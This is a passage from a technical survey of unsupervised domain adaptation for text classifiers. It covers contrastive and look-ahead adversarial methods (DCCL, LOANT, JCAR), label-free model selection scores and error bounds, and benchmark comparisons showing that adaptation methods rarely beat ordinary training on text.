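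The distance between two kinds of text also depends on the encoder. Tran and colleagues combined a discriminator with MMD and raised the F1 of a frozen 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on financial news from 0.309 to 0.637. With the same method, source reviews and target news, FinBERT, which had already been trained on financial text, fell from 0.902 to 0.891. The test set is too small to measure these changes reliably, but a gain of 0.328 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment is useful when the frozen model knows little about the target. A distance based on word counts could therefore mislead the shop, which should instead compute it from the vectors of the model it uses.

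### Other remedies and later tests

The poor DANN results for soft prompts may be specific to this set-up. In *Adversarial Soft Prompt Tuning*, Wu and Shi (2022) combined soft prompts with domain-adversarial training and reported the best results to date on a public sentiment dataset, with one source domain and with several. They gave each domain its own soft prompt, whereas the DANN baseline of Guo and colleagues used one prompt for both domains. Separate prompts might reduce the conflict between the losses, though the two studies used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. Wu and Shi's method also weakens the claim that OPTIMA was the first domain adaptation technique for soft prompts.

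*Enhancing Domain Adaptation through Prompt Gradient Alignment* (2024) keeps the competing losses on the prompt, but treats each domain's loss as a separate objective and aligns their gradients. It also penalises the size of the gradients to prevent overfitting. On models that process both images and text, it reports large improvements over earlier methods. All of these methods need target text, so a shop with no electronics reviews yet could not use them. *Concentrate Attention* (2024) trains prompts for unseen domains without target text, and reports gains in target accuracy of 1.42% for soft prompts and 2.16% for prompts made of ordinary words.

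No published study appears to have tested OPTIMA on a language model newer than T5-large. The two 2026 studies of frozen models, by Tran and colleagues and by Fomin, tested discriminators but no perturbations. It is therefore unknown whether OPTIMA would keep its 2.4-point advantage over VAT on a model that already classifies most target texts correctly.

Transferable Adversarial Training would take less compute to test than OPTIMA, which has to run a forward and backward pass through the whole language model for every ascent step. Liu and colleagues' method needs only stored vectors and a two-layer network. A researcher could run it on the cached vectors that Tran and colleagues used, with a separate set of target texts for the final test.

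## Using perturbed copies to change the encoder

OPTIMA uses perturbed copies to train a soft prompt, and Transferable Adversarial Training uses them to train a small label head, but both leave the encoder unchanged. Teams that already fine-tune all of BERT can also use the copies to change its representations. Domain Confused Contrastive Learning (DCCL; Long and colleagues, 2022) trains the encoder to give a text and its copy similar vectors. Latent-Optimized Adversarial Neural Transfer (LOANT, 2021) moves the text's vector, then computes the classification loss at the new position.

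### Pulling each text toward its copy

Contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to give similar vectors to two versions of the same example and different vectors to different examples. *Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification with Contrastive Learning and Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) introduced it to domain adaptation for text. The main choice is what counts as two versions of an example. Image researchers have paired a photograph of a dog with a cartoon of one. Long and colleagues argue that this fails for text, because a book review and an electronics review differ too much in wording and grammar even when both are positive. They instead pair each review with a perturbed copy of itself.

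DCCL makes the copy with a single step of projected gradient ascent on the domain loss. It adds a little random noise $\delta_0$ to the token embeddings, computes the gradient $g$ of the domain loss there, and takes

$$\delta = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta_0 + \eta\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right), \qquad \eta = \varepsilon = 0.05,$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the return to the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. OPTIMA perturbs only source texts, whereas DCCL perturbs both kinds. The copy of a book review looks less like a book review to the discriminator, and the copy of an electronics review looks less like an electronics review.

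A small extra network $g_c$ turns each representation into a vector $v$ for the contrastive loss. Let $v_i$ belong to review $i$ and $v'_i$ to its copy, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. For a batch of $N$ reviews,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(s(v_i, v'_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\big(s(v_i, v_k)/\tau\big)} .$$

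The numerator rewards similarity between a review and its copy, and the denominator penalises similarity between the review and the others in the batch, its *negatives*. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.5. If a review has a similarity of 0.9 to its copy and of 0.5 and 0.1 to its two negatives, its loss is −0.43. Raising the similarity to the copy to 1 lowers the loss by 0.20, and lowering the 0.5 to 0.3 lowers it by 0.26.

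All the reviews in a batch come from the same domain. If a batch mixed book and electronics reviews, the loss would push the two groups apart, whereas adaptation should bring them closer together.

DCCL also has a consistency loss, which is VAT's penalty applied in both directions. With $p_k$ the label head's probability for class $k$ on the review and $p'_k$ its probability on the copy,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} = \sum_k (p_k - p'_k)\,\log \frac{p_k}{p'_k} .$$

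The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_y + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_d + 0.03\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} .$$

Only the label loss needs labels, so it uses only the source reviews. The other three losses use both domains. One training step runs as follows.

1. Add random noise to the embeddings of a batch of 32 reviews.
2. Take one ascent step on the domain loss to get $\delta$ for each review.
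3. Encode the reviews and their copies.
4. Compute the four losses and take one descent step on all the weights.

Long and colleagues trained for eight epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, which took half an hour per pair of domains on one A100 graphics processor.

Unlike DANN, DCCL has no gradient reversal, so its encoder minimises $\mathcal{L}_d$ along with the other losses. This makes the two domains easier to tell apart, although a weight of 0.001 keeps the effect small. The domain loss also covers the perturbed copies, but the paper defines this part inconsistently. Its equation compares the discriminator's output on the copy with its output on the original, while its algorithm box compares the copy's output with the true domain.

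The contrastive loss must therefore provide the pull toward the target domain. Suppose the encoder acts like a matrix $A$ near a given review. The copy's vector then differs from the original's by $A\delta$, and the contrastive loss shrinks that difference. Since $\delta$ is the change in the embeddings that most confuses the discriminator, the encoder learns to ignore whatever distinguishes book reviews from electronics reviews. DANN has the same goal but uses gradient reversal.

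DCCL could still remove useful information. In the three-class collection, the labelled source reviews are balanced, but 4,817 of the 6,000 unlabelled electronics reviews are positive. Praise is therefore a clue that a review comes from the electronics domain, so $\delta$ may partly change a review's sentiment, and the consistency loss would train the classifier to give the perturbed copy the same prediction as the original. The small perturbation radius limits this damage.

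### Results on reviews

Long and colleagues fine-tuned BERT base on all twelve pairs of domains in each Amazon collection and averaged the results of five runs. They saved the model with the lowest error on labelled source reviews, which the shop could also do. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Three classes, mean of 12 pairs | Three classes, books to electronics | Two classes, mean of 12 pairs |
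|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without adaptation | 60.74 | 52.25 | 88.74 |
| DANN | 61.56 | 54.31 | 88.91 |
| MMD | 62.65 | 58.84 | 89.03 |
| Masked copies, no contrastive loss | 61.40 | 52.74 | not run |
| Back-translated copies, contrastive loss | 63.79 | 59.55 | not run |
| Masked copies, contrastive loss | 65.17 | 60.50 | 90.08 |
| DCCL | 66.68 | 62.36 | 90.48 |

DCCL's gains on three classes are the largest that any unsupervised method has achieved over a fine-tuned BERT in the studies so far. They were greatest where BERT did worst, at 8.9 to 10.1 points on the four pairs where BERT scored below 57%, compared with 2.4 to 7.0 points on the other eight. On the two-class benchmark, DCCL had less error to remove and gained 1.7 points on average, and 3.2 from books to electronics.

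DCCL's results also varied less than DANN's, with an average standard deviation of 0.8 points against 2.8 on the three-class collection. Long and colleagues found that DANN's target accuracy kept falling with longer training. They had to tune the schedule's $\gamma$ between 0.05 and 0.2 instead of using the standard 10, so $\lambda$ never rose above 0.1.

The test reviews are balanced between the three classes, so 62.36% isn't the accuracy the shop can expect on a real stream of electronics reviews, most of which are positive. Long and colleagues chose the temperature and batch size using results on one pair, electronics to books, so labels from that target domain probably influenced the settings.

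### What the discriminator's direction adds

Long and colleagues removed parts of the objective on two of the three-class pairs. As Long and colleagues report, accuracy in per cent was:

| Losses added to the label loss | Electronics to books | Music to beauty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.65 | 55.85 |
| Domain | 67.23 | 58.9 |
| Domain and consistency | 67.85 | 59.1 |
| Domain and contrastive | 70.12 | 64.73 |
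| All three | 70.21 | 64.87 |

The contrastive loss improves accuracy the most. Adding it to the domain loss raises accuracy by 2.9 and 5.8 points, out of total gains of 5.6 and 9.0. The consistency loss adds at most 0.6 points, despite its weight of 5.

The domain loss alone raises accuracy by about 3 points. This is hard to explain as adaptation, because the loss has a tiny weight and trains the encoder to separate the domains. Vernikos and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reversed the sign of AFTER's adversarial weight. Here, part of the gain may come from a difference in weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which Long and colleagues set to 0.0001 for the unadapted BERT and 0.01 for the other models. This would be the case if the first row of the ablation used the lower value.

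The ablation shows that the contrastive loss helps, but not that the discriminator does. The logarithm splits the loss into a part that pulls a review toward its perturbed copy and a part that pushes it away from other reviews. In DCCL those other reviews are unperturbed, so the second part doesn't contain $\delta$. It spreads the reviews of each domain apart, which can by itself make classes easier to separate.

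The baselines roughly show how much the choice of copy matters. Back-translation, which translates a review into German and back, uses no information about domains. With a contrastive loss it gained 3.05 points, about half of DCCL's 5.94. The masking baseline deletes words that are more than five times as frequent in one domain as in the other, which make up about 6% of the text. It uses domain information but no gradient, and it gained 4.43 points. DCCL gained 1.5 points more than masking on the three-class pairs and 0.4 more on the two-class pairs. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the twelve three-class pairs and six of the twelve two-class pairs.

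Domain information in the copies seems to help, and a gradient seems to provide a little more of it than a word count does. However, the paper has no control that uses a random direction or a direction from the label loss. A simple test would replace $g$ with a random vector and keep every loss and setting the same. A random step of length 0.05 hardly changes the discriminator's output, so if accuracy stayed near 66%, the gradient would be adding very little. Dropout alone gives a review two slightly different vectors, which could be enough for the contrastive loss.

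Kuber, Liscio and colleagues (2025), an independent group, later used DCCL on a harder shift in *Signs of Struggle*. They trained a multilingual relative of RoBERTa to detect irrational thought patterns, such as expecting never to be loved again after a breakup. The source texts were English questions from adults to therapists, and the target texts were Dutch teenagers' posts on a children's helpline forum. Plain fine-tuning on the English data reached an F1 of 0.73 on a Dutch translation of that data but only 0.54 on the forum posts, so the teenagers' style was a bigger obstacle than the language.

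With forum posts added to the training data, DCCL scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for training adapters and 0.46 for plain fine-tuning. This was supervised adaptation, because Kuber and colleagues trained on some of their 450 labeled forum posts. Each test fold in their five-fold cross-validation had about 90 posts. The next-best method, which added word-category counts, scored 0.69, and DCCL's lead over it is smaller than the spread between folds.

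Kuber and colleagues also used MMD to measure distances between representations. For posts that contained distorted thinking, the distance between English and Dutch was 0.78 before training, 2.83 after plain fine-tuning and 0.34 after DCCL. Adapters reduced it further, to 0.12, but also left almost no distance between distorted and ordinary posts (0.06 within the Dutch data, against 0.17 for DCCL). These results support the account that DCCL aligns domains without a reversed gradient. MMD depends on the overall scale of the vectors, so the figures for different models are only roughly comparable.

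### Computing the label loss one step ahead

In *Latent-Optimized Adversarial Neural Transfer for Sarcasm Detection* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021), three of the researchers who later built OPTIMA addressed the conflict between the label loss and the domain loss. Their method, LOANT, keeps DANN's reversed gradient and adds a perturbation of BERT's output vector. The method needs labels from both domains.

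Their starting point is ordinary adversarial transfer. BERT turns a text into $z$. A shared layer passes features of $z$ to the discriminator, while each domain also has its own layer and its own label head. Apart from the discriminator, the network minimises $\mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_t - \mathcal{L}_d$, where $\mathcal{L}_s$ and $\mathcal{L}_t$ are the label losses on source and target texts. LOANT first moves each vector up the gradient of the domain loss,

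$$z' = z + \gamma\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial z},$$

and then minimises the same combination of losses, except that it computes the two label losses at the moved vectors $z'$ and only the domain loss at the original $z$.

Here $\gamma$ is a step size, unrelated to the $\gamma$ in DANN's schedule. For the book review at $(1, 1)$, with discriminator weights $(0.6,\, 0.8)$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the vector moves to about $(0.94,\, 0.92)$. The label head has to classify the review correctly from the new vector.

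LOANT takes this step because gradient reversal pushes the encoder to move $z$ in the same direction, so $z'$ is roughly where the vector will be after the discriminator's next push. In ordinary adversarial training, the label loss reflects that push only after it has happened, and the two losses can undo each other's changes. LOANT computes the label loss at $z'$, so each update already allows for the discriminator's effect.

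The idea resembles the *extragradient* method, which minimises a function $F$ by using the gradient one step ahead:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{d}{dw}\, F\!\left(w - \gamma\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\right).$$

LOANT only partly resembles extragradient. Extragradient updates the weights in both steps and uses the same function for each, whereas LOANT's inner step changes the 768 numbers in $z$ using the domain loss, and its outer step uses the label losses.

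The perturbation depends on the encoder's weights $w$, because it depends on $z$. The exact gradient therefore contains a second-order term:

$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial w} + \gamma\, \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial z\, \partial w} .$$

Guo and colleagues set the second term to zero because it takes a lot of computation for BERT's 110 million weights and $\gamma$ is usually very small. For a single feature $z$ and a discriminator $\sigma(az)$ that gives the probability $p$, the exact derivative of $z'$ with respect to $z$ is $1 + \gamma a^2 p(1-p)$, which the approximation replaces with 1. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the exact value is at most 1.0025 when the slope $a$ is 1 but can reach 1.25 when $a$ is 10, so the approximation is worse when the discriminator is steep and the text lies near its boundary. Guo and colleagues don't report the $\gamma$ that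 produced their results.

Without the second-order term, training treats the perturbation as a constant added to $z$. The gradient of the label loss at $z'$ then reaches the encoder through $z$, the vector of the original text. This path worked best for Sun and colleagues on images.

### Results on sarcasm

Guo and colleagues transferred from two large collections of tweets (51,009 and 33,373 for training), labelled automatically by hashtags such as #sarcasm, to two small ones (3,398 and 3,116) that people had labelled. The table gives F1 on sarcastic tweets, from 0 to 100.

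| Source → target | Both tasks, no discriminator | The same with look-ahead | Ordinary adversarial transfer | LOANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptáček → SemEval-18 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 63.5 | 67.0 |
| Ghosh → SemEval-18 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 68.2 |
| Ptáček → iSarcasm | 37.7 | 43.8 | 38.6 | 46.4 |
| Ghosh → iSarcasm | 38.4 | 39.9 | 40.6 | 41.0 |

LOANT beat ordinary adversarial transfer by 3.42 points on average. The discriminator by itself improved on plain training by only 0.9 points on both tasks. More than half of LOANT's gain over ordinary adversarial transfer comes from one dataset pair, Ptáček to iSarcasm, and without it the average gain is just under 2 points. The iSarcasm test set has fewer than 160 sarcastic tweets, and Guo and colleagues gave all methods the same initial weights but report no spread between runs.

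The look-ahead column is the most useful control. That version has no discriminator, and its step on $z$ lowers the label loss instead of raising the domain loss. This makes each example slightly easier, whereas FreeLB makes it harder. The look-ahead version still scored 2.63 points higher than training without the step, and LOANT scored 1.7 points higher again. Much of LOANT's benefit may therefore come from looking ahead, whatever the loss, and not from moving texts toward the other domain.

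LOANT's results also depend heavily on how the checkpoint is chosen. Guo and colleagues selected models by their F1 on labelled target tweets. When they selected by the average F1 on both domains instead, LOANT's score for transfer from Ghosh to iSarcasm fell to 32.2, compared with 39.7 for ordinary adversarial transfer. Its average lead across the four dataset pairs shrank from 3.42 points to about 0.8.

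Target labels also helped with label shift. Only 17.6% of the iSarcasm tweets are sarcastic, compared with about half of the source tweets, and this difference would normally force errors on a matched representation. Guo and colleagues repeated target tweets until both classes were equally common, which the shop couldn't do without labels.

They also tried the look-ahead step in BERT's weights instead of in $z$. That took more than eight times as long as ordinary adversarial transfer, used almost twice the memory, and scored 1.4 points lower. LOANT took 1.9 to 2.6 times as long and used about 1% more memory.

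### How DCCL and LOANT differ

| | DCCL | LOANT |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Token embeddings | BERT's output vector |
| How far | Up to 0.05, whatever the gradient's size | $\gamma$ times the gradient's length, with no upper limit |
| Use of the perturbed version | A partner for the original in the contrastive and consistency losses | A replacement for the original in the label losses |
| Domain gradient on the encoder | Ordinary sign, weight 0.001 | Reversed |
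| Labels | Source only | Source and target |

When the discriminator is confident, its gradient is close to zero, so LOANT's vectors hardly move. LOANT then reduces to ordinary adversarial transfer, which also gets almost no gradient from the discriminator at that point. DCCL divides by the gradient's length, so its copies still move the full distance.

In DCCL, gradients reach all of BERT's weights through both the original and the copy, so training can lower the loss by changing how the encoder responds to a perturbation. In LOANT, the perturbation is applied after the encoder, so training can't make BERT's layers less sensitive to it. Training can only move $z$ to where the label heads still classify correctly after the perturbation.

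The shop could adapt LOANT by dropping $\mathcal{L}_t$. Electronics reviews would then influence training only through the discriminator, and the label loss would use the perturbed positions of the book reviews. Guo and colleagues did not test this version. DCCL needs no such change, and its contrastive loss trains the encoder directly on the electronics reviews.

### Contrastive and adversarial training together

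*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) presents JCAR, a method for images that combines a contrastive loss with DANN's reversed gradient. JCAR first trains the encoder on source and target images, without class labels, to lower the contrastive loss and raise the discriminator's loss. It then freezes the encoder and trains a label head on the source labels.

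JCAR makes two copies of each image with random edits, such as crops, flips and colour changes, so the discriminator has no influence on the copies. Each batch mixes source and target images, and the contrastive loss treats all other images in the batch as negatives. The loss therefore pushes some source and target images apart while the reversed gradient pulls the domains together, a conflict that DCCL avoids.

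The experiments use Office-31, Office-Home and DomainNet, a larger collection with 345 classes. The table gives the mean accuracy, in per cent, of a vision transformer (ViT-B) with and without JCAR over six pairs of domains.

| Starting weights and dataset | ViT-B | With JCAR | Pairs on which JCAR was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Office-31 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 4 of 6 |
| Random, Office-Home | 8.1 | 9.2 | 5 of 6 |
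| Pretrained, Office-31 | 91.9 | 88.6 | 0 of 6 |
| Pretrained, Office-Home | 80.6 | 74.7 | 0 of 6 |
| Pretrained, DomainNet | 44.2 | 37.1 | 0 of 6 |

JCAR helps a little when the network starts from random weights, where accuracy is too low to be useful, and lowers accuracy on all eighteen pairs when it starts from pretrained weights. With a randomly initialized ResNet, an older image network, it beat DANN on four of the six Office-31 pairs but had a lower mean accuracy, 24.7% against 29.1%. Text classifiers almost always start from pretrained models, so the pretrained results are the closer comparison. Jiao and colleagues did not remove the parts of the method one at a time, so the contrastive loss, the reversed gradient or the freezing could each have caused the drop in accuracy.

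They also prove a bound on how much worse the label head does than the best possible one. With enough unlabelled data, it shrinks with the number $m$ of labelled source examples as

$$m^{-\beta/(2\beta + d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the representation and $\beta$ measures how smooth the ideal functions are. They stress that the rate depends on $d$ and not on the far larger number of pixels. For their own setting of $d = 256$, and with $\beta = 1$, halving the bound would take $2^{258}$ times as many labels. The transfer to the target domain also rests on an assumption that the source and target vectors have the same distribution and the same labelling rule. The second half of that assumption is what fails when an encoder swaps the classes.

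## Telling whether a gain is real without target labels

DANN, OPTIMA and DCCL all have settings that training does not determine, such as the strength λ of the domain loss, the perturbation radius ε and the step at which to stop. In ordinary classification, a researcher trains several versions and keeps the one with the fewest errors on held-out labelled text. The shop can't run that test on electronics reviews because it has no labelled ones.

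The rule for selecting a model can matter as much as the adaptation method. LOANT lost most of its lead over ordinary adversarial transfer when its developers stopped selecting models solely by their performance on labelled target tweets.

### Choosing on source data

The simplest rule is to keep the version that does best on held-out book reviews. It uses only labels the shop has, and it catches severe failures, because a DANN run that has lost the sentiment signal will usually score badly on books too, as in Karouzos and colleagues' experiments.

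Source validation is biased against adaptation, though. The domain loss usually competes with the label loss, so source accuracy tends to be highest when λ is near 0. This probably explains why Tan and colleagues' random search selected a tiny discriminator weight for one dataset. Source validation can also stop training too late, because target accuracy can fall while source accuracy is still rising, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments.

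A shop with labels for several product categories could do better by holding out one category at a time. With books, DVDs and kitchen goods, it would train on two categories, test on the third, and average the scores from the three possible splits. It would then retrain on all three categories with the settings that had the best average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that this method assumes the new domain comes from the same population of domains as the old ones. That assumption is reasonable for another product category, but much less so for tweets.

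### Choosing on target labels

Tuning on labelled target text avoids the problem only by dropping the assumption that there are no target labels, and anyone with those labels could train on them. Tuning this way is still common. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025), a paper on images, notes that the accuracies in one of its comparisons are each method's best, as judged by the target labels.

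Reporting the best of many runs inflates the result even if the settings make no difference. DCCL's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. With that much variation, the best result from 20 equally good settings will on average be about 1.5 points too high, which is as large as many of the gains in the literature.

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared the same methods tuned with and without target labels, and some lost up to 10% accuracy without them.

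Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers who use target labels to choose settings call the results "oracle" results and limit access to those labels. In their own oracle runs, they tried 20 settings per algorithm, once each, without early stopping. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

### Scores that need no target labels

Importance-weighted validation starts from the source labels and gives more weight to book reviews that resemble electronics reviews. A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of both supplies the weights. If it gives a review the probability $D(z)$ of being source text, then

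$$w(x) = \frac{1 - D(z)}{D(z)}, \qquad \hat R_T(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i].$$

This estimate is right on average if the two domains share a labelling rule, the source covers the target and the domain classifier is accurate. It is very noisy when the domains are far apart. Suppose the shop holds out 1,000 book reviews, of which 999 get $D = 0.99$ and one gets $D = 0.1$. Each of the 999 has a weight of about 0.01, while the other has a weight of 9, which is 47% of the total. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the classifier labels that one review correctly.

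*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026; originally 2019) computes the weights from the adapted representations instead, and adds a correction that reduces the variance. Representations from the two domains overlap more after adaptation, so the weights are less extreme. This creates a problem for adversarial methods. If DANN matches the domains perfectly, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, every weight is 1, and the estimate equals the ordinary source error. If the encoder has also swapped the classes, the true target error is 100%, but the estimate still looks excellent.

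Other scores use the predictions on target text. Prediction entropy measures how uncertain they are, so it favours confident models, even when they are wrong. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* chooses its own models by the nuclear norm, the quantity that DALN trains on. The nuclear norm also rewards predictions spread evenly over the classes. *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) proposes a metric that combines properties of the classifier's weights with properties of the representations.

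In circular validation, the shop would adapt a classifier from books to electronics and use it to label the electronics reviews. It would then adapt a second classifier from those labeled reviews back to books and count how many of the true book labels that classifier gets right.

The table gives the correlations Lalou and colleagues measured between such scores and true target accuracy, across 20 methods that work on fixed features.

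| Score | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on target labels | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | 0.56 |
| MixVal (consistency on mixtures of target examples) | 0.34 |
| You and colleagues' estimate, prediction entropy, neighbourhood density | 0.06 or less |

Even the better scores are a rough guide. When circular validation or importance weighting gave a score near 1, true accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 1. The correlations also pool several datasets, so part of the 0.71 may come from easy datasets having both high scores and high accuracy, which would not help the shop choose between two values of ε. Lalou and colleagues left circular validation out of their neural-network experiments because training every network twice took too much compute.

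### Bounding the target error with a critic

Another approach gives up on estimating the target error and looks for an upper limit on it. Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 method, Dis², trains a second classifier, the *critic* $c$, to agree with the shop's classifier $h$ on books and to disagree with it as often as possible on electronics. The critic stands in for the worst plausible truth about the electronics labels. Writing $\mathrm{dis}_S$ and $\mathrm{dis}_T$ for the rates at which $h$ and $c$ disagree on source and target text, the limit is

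$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + \mathrm{dis}_T(h,c) - \mathrm{dis}_S(h,c) + \sqrt{\frac{(n+4m)\log(1/\delta)}{2nm}} .$$

The last term covers sampling error for $n$ source and $m$ target texts, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The limit is much tighter than one based on Ben-David and colleagues' divergence because $h$ is fixed here, while their divergence takes the worst case over all pairs of classifiers.

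The critic in Dis² has conflicting training goals where the domains overlap. A review that praises clear instructions could be about a cookbook or a router, and the critic has to agree with $h$ on it as a book review but disagree as an electronics review. Mishra and Liu (2025) show in *ODD* that this conflict makes the critic too pessimistic, and they propose an overlap-aware version, also called ODD.

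1. Train a small domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target vectors.
2. For each target text, record the probability $s(x)$ that it comes from the target domain. A low value marks a text in the overlap.
3. Record the predictions of $h$ on all the texts.
4. Start the critic as a copy of $h$.
5. Train the critic to lower the sum of two averages. One is the usual log loss on source texts, with the predictions of $h$ as the labels. The other is a loss on target texts that falls as the critic disagrees with $h$, multiplied by $s(x)$.
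6. Repeat the training 30 times and keep the critic with the largest gap between target and source disagreement.
7. Put its disagreement rates into the formula.

In step 5, an electronics review that looks like a book review has a small $s(x)$, so the critic gains little by disagreeing on it.

Suppose $h$ gets 10% of books wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of books and 18% of electronics reviews. The first three terms give 10 + 18 − 3 = 25%. With 2,000 reviews from each domain and $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term adds 7.6 points, so the shop could expect an accuracy of at least 67.4%. The sampling term alone is larger than almost every gain reported on text. The shop can therefore use ODD to detect that a classifier may be failing, but not to tell whether DCCL beats plain BERT by two points.

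Mishra and Liu tested ODD on ten image datasets. The table shows how far each predicted accuracy was from the true accuracy, and how often the prediction was a valid lower limit. It lists ordinary classifiers separately from those trained with DANN or CDAN.

| Estimate | Ordinary: average error | Ordinary: valid | Adversarial: average error | Adversarial: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, based on the classifier's confidence | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.3 points | 20% |
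| Dis² | 15.3 points | 99% | 8.8 points | 75% |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% | 7.4 points | 73% |

The limit should fail about 1% of the time at $\delta = 0.01$, but it failed for 27% of the adversarially trained classifiers. Mishra and Liu explain that adversarial training can remove important information about the target and make the domains overlap, which ODD then counts as evidence of good performance. Dis² fails almost as often on these classifiers. Both methods assume that one labelling rule in the critic's class fits both domains, so they set the joint error $J$ to zero, but DANN can raise $J$.

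Their one text experiment used online comments labelled as toxic or not. The source comments did not mention Black people, and the target comments did. A linear classifier on BERT vectors had an accuracy of about 75% on the source and 65% on the target. Dis² gave a lower bound of 58% on the target accuracy, and ODD gave 63%. These bounds are useful, but they come from one pair of domains and a classifier without adaptation.

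### Comparisons that tuned every method alike

If no score can choose reliably, published results need a common selection rule, and several large comparisons have imposed one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed (July 2020) contains only images, so only its lesson on tuning applies here. They ran nine algorithms, including DANN, on seven datasets with three selection rules. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training did as well as the best methods. On Office-Home, it reached 67.5%, against 65.5% for the best earlier published result. Part of that lead comes from a larger network and more varied training images, so earlier papers had compared their methods with weak baselines.

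Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added unlabelled data to eight datasets. Two of them are text datasets, one for predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews by new reviewers and one for detecting toxic comments. They tuned every method by random search on labelled data from domains separate from both the training and test domains, so the tuning used no information about the test domains. DANN scored below ordinary training on all six datasets where they ran it, though on two of them the difference was at most 0.3 points. The cause is probably not a faulty implementation, because the same code beat ordinary training on a standard test of adapting from photographs to sketches.

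Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) varied the class shares of the target data in *RLSbench*. They made 560 pairs of source and target from 14 datasets, some with the original target shares and others with increasingly severe random shifts in those shares, and trained more than 30,000 models. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the source-only model on held-out source data, then used the same values for every method. They left DANN's weight at 1.0 without tuning it, so their results don't show what a well-tuned DANN could do.

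The table gives the text results in per cent. For Amazon, the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. For the WILDS comments, it is the lowest accuracy on any demographic group. For RLSbench, which has only one text dataset, it is the average accuracy over all class shares.

| Method | WILDS, Amazon | WILDS, comments | RLSbench, comments | RLSbench, corrected for class shares |
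|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.2 | 66.6 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| DANN | 53.3 | not run | 86.6 | 88.8 |
| CDAN | not run | not run | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Training on the model's own confident predictions | 52.3 | 66.9 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| Continued pretraining | 53.9 | 65.7 | not run | not run |
| Training with true labels for the unlabelled text | 56.4 | 69.4 | not run | not run |

On text, no adaptation method clearly beats ordinary training. There was little to gain in WILDS, where even true labels for all the extra text added only 2.2 and 2.8 points (last row). But neither benchmark is a hard test of new kinds of text, because the Amazon reviews differ only in who wrote them and the RLSbench comments come from different sets of online articles.

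The correction in the last column does more than any adaptation method. Garg and colleagues estimate the target's class shares $\hat p_T$ with the same kind of equations that give the weights for source reviews. They then adjust each prediction:

$$P'(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\hat p_T(k)\,P(y=k \mid x)}{\sum_j \hat p_T(j)\,P(y=j \mid x)} .$$

This version of the correction assumes training on balanced classes. If the shop's classifier gives a review a 40% probability of being positive, and an estimated 80% of electronics reviews are positive, the adjusted probability is $0.32/(0.32 + 0.12) = 73\%$. The correction added 2.3 points to ordinary training without a discriminator or retraining. Such gains are easier when the target classes are very uneven, because guessing the common class is then often right.

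Garg and colleagues also found that, on text, stopping by target accuracy instead of source accuracy changed results by about 2 points. With the corrections for class shares, the difference was negligible.

More recent comparisons found similar results. Lalou and colleagues tested their 20 methods on language-model vectors reduced to 50 dimensions and chose settings without target labels. On Amazon reviews, a classifier trained on the source reached 70%, one trained on target labels reached 73%, and none of the 20 methods exceeded 70%. On newsgroup posts, the same two classifiers reached 59% and 100%, while matching covariances (CORAL) reached 73% and two other methods reached 97%. Tan and colleagues (2026) also found no average benefit from DANN.

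### Another use for the same unlabelled text

The shop could also use its unlabelled reviews for continued pretraining, as Karouzos and colleagues did with UDALM. *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?* (Uppaal, Li and Hu, 2024) tests this approach on models that write their answers as text. The model first fills in blanks in unlabelled source and target text, then learns to answer questions such as "Is this sentence positive or negative?" from source labels.

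They compared it with UDAPTER, which uses MMD to match the domains at every layer. The table gives mean target accuracy for a T5 model over 40 pairs of domains, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

| Test | Continued pretraining | UDAPTER | Trained on labels from both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, 20 pairs | 89.3% (0.5) | 89.0% (2.2) | 92.7% (0.5) |
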